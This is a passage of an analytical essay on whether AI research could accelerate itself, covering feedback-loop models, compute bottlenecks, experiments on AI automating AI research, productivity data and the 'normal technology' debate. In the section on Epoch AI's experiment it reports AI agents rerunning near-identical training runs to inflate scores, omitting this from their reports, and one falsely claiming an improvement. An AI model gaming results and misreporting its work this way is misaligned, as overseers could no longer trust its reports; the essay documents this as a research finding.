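| Doubling of efficiency | Total strength 0.8 | Total strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 10.4 months |
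| Fifth | 20.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 41.8 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten together | 20 years | 5.8 years |

In the stronger case, the intervals add up to a finite total, as in the speed-doubling calculation, and the formula reaches infinity in less than eight years. A forecaster who saw only the first two doublings would have to notice a difference of about three months to tell which case applied.

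The elasticities may not stay constant, however, so any acceleration may be brief. Suppose training has two stages of 50 hours each, and AI can improve the algorithms for only one of them. Making that stage ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, but no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed.

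Money adds further loops, because a company with better models earns more, buys more computers and data, and trains still better models. Computing is then no longer an outside input. With these loops included, progress accelerates if three terms add up to more than one. In the weaker case above, the research loop contributes 0.6 (its strength of 0.3 divided by 1 − 0.5). If the loops through sales and investment contributed another 0.5, progress would accelerate, although research alone could not sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues expect these loops to be slower than the research loop, because companies have to sell the product, raise the money and build the data centres.

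### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises an AI model's score by about 4.5 points. They also assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so each doubling of research effort has produced one doubling of efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double the amount of research, which means about 15 per cent more research per point.

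Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure of 15 per cent per point with progress since February 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic have reported that its models make them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people overrate their own gains and research needs experiments as well as engineers. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. However, an average over the period understates the present value, because each new point seems to help researchers more than earlier ones did.

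The 15 per cent threshold is as uncertain as the 9 per cent estimate. It depends on how much efficiency researchers have gained for their effort, and estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold. The table varies only the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Basis | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 42% |
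| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, large models | 18% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 15% |
| 10-fold | Later estimate that includes all stages of training | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would already be enough to reach the threshold. But research inputs have also begun to grow faster. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If progress in 2026 required that much more input, the threshold is higher. The calibration is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for determining which side of the threshold we are on.

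### Can more thinking replace more computing?

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a thousand automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for computers. Whether they would depends on how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

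Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If companies responded by buying a lot more computing power per employee, they were presumably replacing people's effort with computation. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern, and they estimate the elasticity at 2.58. At that elasticity, if researchers and computing start with equal weight, a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same computers would get about 330 times as much research done.

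But a useful experiment needed far more computation in 2024 than in 2014, because the models had grown. So Whitfill and Wu also measured research computing by the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best model. These experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries, yet companies did not replace them with people. This version gives an elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that a thousand times as many researchers with the same computers would discover nothing extra.

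In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion can happen without new computers if the elasticity is above one and ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below one, an explosion without new computers happens only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that progress would explode with human researchers alone, which they consider fairly implausible.

The data can't settle the matter. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Nobody had published how much computing these companies used for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI used a third as much for research as for training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This holds the number of large experiments constant, but the second version needs that number to vary, and they warn that that version's result could be badly wrong. A later estimate, cited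 by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The two figures are very far apart, though they may rest on different definitions of research.

Gundlach's results give some independent support to the pessimistic version, because an idea whose benefit appears only in large models is hard to discover with small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues reply, with good reason, that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they had large computers. If computing stopped growing, they would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

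### More workers and better workers

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, objects that standard models treat many mediocre researchers as a substitute for one brilliant one, which they may not be. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

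If computing and human staff are fixed, an intelligence explosion requires AI both to run on less computing and to learn new tasks. If AI needs less computing but can't take on new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If it learns new tasks but needs as much computing for each task as before, the same computers have to spread their time over more work. Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns must be above one for the acceleration to last.

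The return on efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli's central figures for these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, which give a return of 1.07, barely enough for AI progress to drive itself.

For capability, Tadepalli started with measurements from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and slightly less than half of the growth came from better software. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above one.

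When he varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of his simulations. He rightly says that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only summarise published estimates. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, and held in 80 per cent of the simulations. It is also useful in practice, because learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

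The model leaves out experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, a lack of computers for experiments could stop an explosion that both of Tadepalli's conditions allow. Gundlach's work raises a related problem for the efficiency figure, because only about 0.09 a year of past progress in training was independent of scale. If that were all the progress available with fixed computing, the return would be about 0.1 instead of 1.07. Tadepalli includes that low figure among the four estimates he combines, but focuses mostly on falling prices for running models, which is closer to what his model needs.

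The capability figure also has a weakness, because METR's tasks may not represent AI research. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty kinds of AI research task and rated how far current systems automate each. It calls this a first attempt and asks readers to point out missing tasks.

### Giving AI the research to do

Epoch AI has also tested directly whether AI can do this work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither system had seen that method's paper, and neither had internet access.

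On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve on the existing one, though Fable 5 claimed it did. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, although they noted in their reasoning that this would inflate the result. Their reports mentioned it only in passing or not at all. A laboratory that used such agents would have to pay people to check everything, which weakens the link between capability and discovery.

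The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer systems, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, yet they still fell short of its result. So the agents had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out. But the experiment covers only one paper, and Owen and Bye add that recent systems score far better than those of a year ago would have.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay based on two case studies, argues that most tests leave out much of AI research because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but their results are consistent with Epoch AI's experiment.

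Agents do better, at least at first, when the task is to improve a number that a computer can check. METR tried them on a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's 2026 report on this test, each further 1 per cent improvement costs roughly 2,500 dollars of human work. With up to 10,000 dollars to spend, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 gained nothing. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars, human work achieved more per dollar. This pattern would stop the loop early, because more copies of the agents would soon find nothing new.

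Reports from inside the AI companies are more favourable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of research tasks that agents complete alone rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for watching over training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30 per cent of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months. This suggests that they find the agents useful, although they might offer less if they actually had to give up the computing power.

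Cunningham and colleagues had asked for randomised trials that measure how much extra research an increase in capability produces. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a small step in that direction. METR randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If that held for all AI research, it would meet the 15 per cent threshold as long as Fable 5 scored no more than about four points above Opus 4.6. But the trial used a task whose results a computer can check, and people's working time is only one input to research.

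The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from a METR investigation of Anthropic. As Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The analysis of bottlenecks is the part of the report most relevant to this question, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted it.

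The METR report and Epoch AI's experiment are compatible, because an agent that cannot complete a research project alone can still save researchers half their week. A doubling of speed does not show that the loop has passed the threshold, because the companies were adding staff and computers throughout. To find out, a company would have to stop adding both and see whether progress kept speeding up, and none has tried this.

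### From AI research to everything else

Even a loop above the threshold might change little outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The condition for the loop depends only on narrow capabilities. An AI system could become superhuman at speeding up the programs that train AI, and so at improving itself at that task, without getting any better at running a hospital.

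AI progress could plausibly accelerate first in work that is easy to check, such as software, mathematics and perhaps parts of chemistry. A computer can check within minutes whether a program runs faster, and an AI system can learn from millions of such attempts. Work that is hard to judge, such as hospital management, would improve slowly, because nobody can check a million management decisions and the data to learn from may not exist. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept helping with this kind of work, and a shortage of data could prevent that.

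Progress in one narrow area could still spread to others. A system looking for faster ways to train might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning after its developers release it. The lack of data on hospital management would then matter less, and an acceleration that began in AI training could extend to managing hospitals.

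## What have computing and AI changed outside the laboratory so far?

Computers had been spreading through hospitals, offices and shops for decades before today's AI systems existed, so their economic record is our longest test of what computing does to a society. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for about thirty years by then, yet output per hour had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than before.

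A revival lasted from about 1995 to about 2004. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel used growth accounting to estimate how much information technology (IT) contributed.

| Period | Growth of output per hour | Contribution of IT |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 to 1995 | 1.6% a year | 0.8 points |
| 1995 to 2004 | 3.1% a year | 1.5 points |
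| 2004 to 2012 | 1.6% a year | 0.6 points |

The last column covers the IT equipment and software that firms installed, plus the productivity gains of the industries that made them. By this measure, IT accounts for about half of the revival and more than half of the slowdown. The column excludes gains such as those a supermarket made by using its computers to run its warehouses better, so IT probably contributed more to the revival than the column shows.

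The slowdown in productivity growth is a bigger problem for a forecast based on computing than the long wait before 1995. Productivity growth halved after 2004, even though chip makers kept putting more transistors on each chip. It was only about 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

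Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had available in the 1970s, but that its user is not 100 million times more productive. At 2 per cent a year, income per person grows only about 2.7-fold in half a century. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones also notes that falling prices have kept computing's share of income small.

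Counting transistors exaggerates the gap, because nobody expected doubling the transistors in a word processor to double the number of letters people wrote on it. American growth has stayed near 2 per cent for 150 years, and Jones also mentions that inventions such as electricity and semiconductors may have kept it from slowing. If so, we should compare actual growth with what it would have been without computers, and nobody knows that figure.

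### Late benefits and free ones

Defenders of computing reply to these figures that the benefits come late and that the statistics miss them. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, combines the two replies. Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 people off their normal work to redesign how everyone uses new software. Measured output drops from 100 to 90, because the national accounts mostly don't count a better way of working as a product. If the 10 later return to their normal work and the redesign makes all 100 people 20 per cent more productive, measured output rises by a third, from 90 to 120. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

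This fits the years up to 2004 fairly well and matches what Paul David found about electric motors. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment linked to computers and software would put American total factor productivity in 2017 about 16 per cent above the official level. That is a big correction, but if the gap built up over forty years, it adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. The J-curve also needs a time limit, because without one its defenders could explain away any weak figures as the bottom of the J.

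Free goods are the other omission. GDP, the value of everything a country produces, depends on what people pay, so a free online map adds little to it and can reduce it by replacing a paper one. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. He also recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998, when the productivity revival was already three years old, that the internet's economic effect would prove no greater than the fax machine's.

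Syverson tested whether such uncounted gains could explain the slowdown in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). American output in 2015 would have been about 2.7 trillion dollars higher without the slowdown, and published estimates of the value of free digital services were far smaller than that. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, regardless of how much IT they used. Free goods have made people better off, but the uncounted gains are too small to hide a transformation of the economy.

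### Data centres and GDP

AI's largest measurable effect so far comes from building the machines rather than using them. In October 2025, Fortune reported the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American GDP growth in the first half of that year, though it made up only 4 per cent of GDP. A few months later, economists at Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth at "basically zero", according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

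They disagreed mainly over imports, which GDP leaves out. If an American shop buys a sofa from China for 500 dollars and sells it for 1,000, GDP rises by roughly the 500-dollar difference. Computer equipment, much of it made in Asia, accounts for about three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* reports an estimate that spending on computers contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2 per cent growth in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports.

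In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate the boom's effect on American GDP more fully. Americans now spend about 840 billion dollars a year on data centres and related equipment, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, more than they spent on telecommunications at the height of the 1990s boom. Without the rise in this spending since mid-2024, GDP would be about 0.3 per cent lower. Including the boom in AI shares, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, raises the estimated effect to 0.6 per cent.

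Those gains don't show whether AI is useful, because a programme to build equally expensive pyramids, with the same share of imported stone, would have raised demand in much the same way. Furman left AI's effect on productivity out of the simulation, and describes the signs of such an effect as "debatable and not large". The boom may also have displaced other projects, because it pushes up interest rates. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent.

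### Productivity and jobs

American output per hour has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022, nearly twice the rate of 2013 to 2019. Philip Luck argues in a CSIS analysis that this was mostly because firms shed surplus staff they had kept through 2020 and 2021, though the timing suggests AI, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Output is growing about as fast as it did before, but working hours are growing more slowly, whereas in the 1990s boom output itself sped up. Total factor productivity, corrected for how hard firms work their existing staff and machines, rose by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026.

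Luck also compared industries using six measures of exposure to AI, one of them built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the measures predicted which industries had cut hours or raised productivity, but the amount of surplus labour in 2021 did predict the cuts in hours. The industry productivity figures end in 2024, however, so they don't cover the much better systems of the past two years.

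Economists at the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), based on work they mostly finished in June 2026. They judge that AI has had small effects on productivity and the labour market so far, and that most of the productivity pickup began before generative AI spread. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The economists still think large and lasting productivity gains are likely.

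Software is the most informative industry, because AI is very good at programming and few laws restrict its use there. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code its engineers accept. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examined several prominent layoffs that companies or journalists had blamed on AI, and found other reasons each time. The payments company Block, for example, had tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State has asked companies since March 2025 to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

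Companies have reasons to leave that box empty, so the figure is a weak estimate of AI's effect. Better evidence comes from a survey of more than a thousand executives, in which 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent had done so because of AI they were already using. Forecasts about AI therefore seem to have led to more job losses than its actual use has.

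Layoff counts also leave out people whom firms never hire. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that finds AI's effect mainly in slower hiring, and the Federal Reserve economists see some effect on workers early in their careers. To explain why programming jobs have survived, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that customers can rely on. AI speeds up the building. They say that better AI alone will not automate the other two parts. That is too confident, because an AI system could also interview customers and test the product, though customers may still want a person to answer for the result.

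### Mathematics and everything else

Mathematics has changed far faster. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Some 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours and used computing and electricity worth at least ten million dollars, according to Kristjan Port's commentary for Estonia's public broadcaster, *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*. In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Human researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

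In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude for about six weeks, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had expected no proof before 2050, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers confirmed it within about a day. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*.

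The management scholar Gautam Mukunda argues in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026) that these mathematical problems needed computers, existing mathematical knowledge and a reliable way to check answers, all of which the AI companies already had. He contrasts them with cancer research, where results can take years. He also cites the Manhattan Project, in which Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the atomic bomb, took 4 per cent of the budget, and the plants that made uranium and plutonium took 80 per cent. The project is a good example of ideas that needed heavy industry, but the 4 per cent does not measure how much the physicists mattered, because the bomb was impossible without them.

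AI has advanced first where it depends on the fewest other things, as a multi-factor model predicts. But a single-driver model could have predicted the same order, with hospitals and building sites following as soon as AI is good enough for them. The two models differ about work that AI can already do well, which should change quickly if only capability matters.

Radiology suggests otherwise. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. According to Jones, there are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. They also do more than read scans. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says nobody has identified an ability in which radiologists outperform AI that would explain their survival. Radiology and software are only two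 professions, and AI could not do the whole job in either, so these cases favour the multi-factor view but do not settle the matter.

Even in mathematics, some things have not sped up. Tao said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof, since mathematicians value a proof for the new ways of thinking it gives them. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of these two solutions, will not consider an award until at least two years after publication. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the Riemann result has no immediate practical applications.

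A security threat can make a technical advance spread faster, as in cryptography. In early December, American security agencies and companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, links their warning to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Jones had predicted that weak links would delay AI's benefits but could speed up its harms, because an attacker needs to break only one. The threat has persuaded institutions to hurry, but they still have to replace the vulnerable software.

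### What has slowed or redirected AI

Money has had the clearest effect on the pace of AI, because most of the growth in training computation came from companies spending more. Morgan Stanley expects the five largest buyers to invest over 800 billion dollars in 2026 and 1.1 trillion in 2027. In early November, Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that some investors doubted the financing and returns of AI and feared that the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. It is too early to tell whether the fall in share prices will reduce that construction. Furman estimates that the American economy would grow about half a percentage point less in the following year if the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared. AI research would probably suffer much more, since its supply of new computers depends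 on the boom.

Equipment shortages also affect the pace. Carollo and colleagues report sharp price rises for memory chips and other data-centre goods as demand outpaces production, so each billion dollars buys fewer machines. Electricity has so far added to costs and influenced the choice of site, but it has not stopped total investment from rising. Builders are responding to the demand for power, and spending on power projects rose by 6 per cent over the past year, while non-residential construction other than power projects and data centres fell by 13 per cent.

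Governments have mostly changed where people develop AI and who can use it. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the data centres are in other countries. The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The slowdown would be smaller for the world as a whole, because American companies could buy the chips and keep developing AI.

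Government control over releases has caused shorter delays. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers got them back on 1 July, less than three weeks later. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats this as part of an unofficial licensing system. The department's action delayed use of the models but did not forbid Anthropic to develop better ones.

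School bans change only how AI is used. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (Education Week, 2026) reports that New York City has barred younger pupils from using generative AI and that Los Angeles has suspended its use by all students. Neither decision reduces the supply of chips or slows research, and pupils can still use AI at home.

### Is AI a normal technology?

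The best-known recent statement of the multi-factor view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people kept control of the technology. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk objected that a change on the scale of electricity seems rather abnormal, and Narayanan agreed that everyone should take AI seriously.

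Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism and separate three stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products. Each stage has its own limits:

- Researchers crowd around fashionable ideas and neglect others.
- A product has to work reliably, not just do well in tests. One hospital system for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases in practice.
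- Adopters have to learn new habits, reorganise their work and satisfy the law. Of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that many of these limits lie outside AI systems, so the systems cannot remove them by improving their own design.

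AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace. Hospitals hesitated over sepsis software, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without involving their institutions. The paper argues that AI companies matter most as users, followed by governments and armed forces. This is convincing about the companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. It is less convincing about the whole economy, because quick adoption doesn't always remove other delays. For example, a doctor can get a second opinion from a chatbot in a minute without shortening the queue for an operating theatre.

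The AI Futures Project also disputes the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers could not safely scale up their trials. It argues that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay reflected how much experience those systems needed, and future systems may need less. That is a good reason not to assume that future systems will also take twenty years. But teenagers start with sixteen years' experience of the physical world, and a company putting the same software into a hundred thousand cars has to prove more about its safety than a single new driver does.

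The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, and do it better. This leaves out permission and trust, since a court could refuse to let a machine sentence defendants however good its judgement was. The essay *ai is not normal technology* makes a sounder objection, that a gradual start does not show that the later effects will resemble those of earlier technologies. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, for example, growth stays near normal for decades even in the version where it eventually explodes.

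Events since April 2025 have contradicted Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about invention but supported those about adoption. They expected that AI would probably need to interact with people or experiment on them to extend scientific knowledge, and they doubted that many tasks were like chess, where computation alone can far surpass people. Proving theorems has turned out to be more like chess than they expected. Outside research, the figures for productivity and layoffs look much as they predicted, and the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, finds the adoption of generative AI boring.

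Narayanan has also narrowed the claim. In 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their account would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the account holds unless and until there is a break with the past, "such as through recursive self-improvement". He still doubts that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work, but he is closer to his critics, because both sides now accept that the answer could depend on the research loop inside the AI companies.

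### Changes that GDP misses

GDP poorly measures some of the changes that a singularity forecast is about. In the World Bank slides, Narayanan observes that most office work now passes through the internet, which would have sounded absurd when the internet was new, but that the effect on productivity was small.

Even a small amount of AI use can change politics. In April 2025, several news outlets suspected that the White House had taken its tariff formula from a chatbot, because four popular AI models recommended the same method. The government denied it. If the suspicion was right, a conversation of a few minutes affected world trade, and a survey of working hours would not have detected that effect.

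Among AI's effects on private life, Narayanan and Kapoor point to attachments to AI companions and to delusions that chatbots seem to have encouraged in some users. Most observers had expected neither. They had expected people to use AI to manipulate elections, which by September 2025 had not happened on the scale they feared. GDP includes spending on companion subscriptions but does not measure how the companions affect users' marriages.

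Changes in education are even harder to see in the national accounts. Statisticians value state schools largely by what they cost to run, so measured output would hardly change if AI doubled or halved how much pupils learned. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators, the writer Audrey Watters (2026) objects to calling AI normal and treats the word as rhetoric as well as description. Schools may already be changing a great deal, but nobody has a measure of how fast, which a forecast of accelerating change would need.

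## Do forecasts with many factors beat forecasts with one?

A forecaster who included schools, politics and private life as well as computing would have to quantify each factor and its effects on the others. Societies change through many interacting causes, so such a model could describe that change more accurately than a chart of chip prices. It could still make worse predictions, because the forecaster would have to estimate every number from limited data.

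Suppose a bakery sells 12, 18, 33, 38 and 52 loaves a day in its first five years. The underlying trend is 10 more loaves each year, and luck moves sales up or down by two or three. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its level and its slope. The best line misses each year's sales by up to three loaves and forecasts 61 for the sixth year, close to the trend's 60. A curve with five adjustable numbers passes exactly through all five points but forecasts 132. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the curve matches luck that won't repeat as well as the trend. Adding causes to a forecast can also lead to overfitting. With only five years of data, a baker who gave adjustable weights to rainfall, wages, flour prices and the number of tourists could usually match every year perfectly and still forecast badly.

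Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of a forecast into two parts:

expected error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences in outcome between cases that have the same value for every factor in the model. Learning error comes from misjudging the average outcome of such cases. A relevant new factor lowers irreducible error but can raise learning error. If it lowers irreducible error from 50 to 45 and raises learning error from 5 to 15, total error rises from 55 to 60, although the model has become more realistic. Learning error can grow very quickly as factors are added. A model with 1,000 factors, any two of which can interact, has 500,500 numbers to estimate.

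More cases reduce learning error, but a singularity forecaster has only one world economy to study. Hanson counted just two past changes in its growth mode.

### Events that change each other's chances

In 1966 the forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis, which starts from experts' judgements instead of data. The experts estimate how likely each event is, then how much it would change the chances of the others.

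Suppose forecasters give a 60 per cent chance that computing becomes ten times cheaper by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that robots do most factory work by then. If computing does become that cheap, they raise the chance for robots to 45 per cent. These three invented figures determine the whole table.

| | Robots do most factory work | Robots do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing ten times cheaper | 27% | 33% | 60% |
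| Computing not ten times cheaper | 3% | 37% | 40% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The top left figure, 27 per cent, is 45 per cent of 60 per cent, and subtraction gives the rest. Without cheaper computing, the chance of the robots is only 3 in 40, or 7.5 per cent. A forecaster who treated the events as unrelated would have put the chance of both at 18 per cent instead of 27. The table can also show when the experts' estimates contradict each other. If they had said 60 per cent instead of 45, the chance of both events would be 36 per cent, more than the 30 per cent they gave the robots in total.

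With more events, a computer picks one at random, uses its probability to draw whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others, and repeats this until every event is decided. Thousands of runs show which combinations are common. But forecasters must make 100 judgements for ten events and 400 for twenty, and these cover only pairs of events. The method can show that beliefs are inconsistent, but not that they are true.

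### World3

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome by Donella Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model of the world called World3. World3 is a system dynamics model, which means it tracks quantities that accumulate, such as people, machines and pollution, and that affect each other through feedback and delays. In the model, factories produce the capital for more factories, farms and mines. As minerals and fuels run low, mining takes a growing share of that capital and leaves less for food, services and new factories. Output then falls, followed by population.

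Meadows and her colleagues ran the model under different assumptions to study how the world might behave, not to forecast particular years. They stressed that removing one limit lets growth continue until it meets another. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared four of the runs with real data, using the 2004 version of the model.

| Run | Assumptions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
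| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Shortage of resources causes collapse |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Pollution causes collapse |
| Comprehensive technology | Twice the resources and exceptionally fast innovation | The cost of technology causes declines but no collapse |
| Stabilized world | The same technology, and people choose smaller families and less industrial output | Population and welfare level off |

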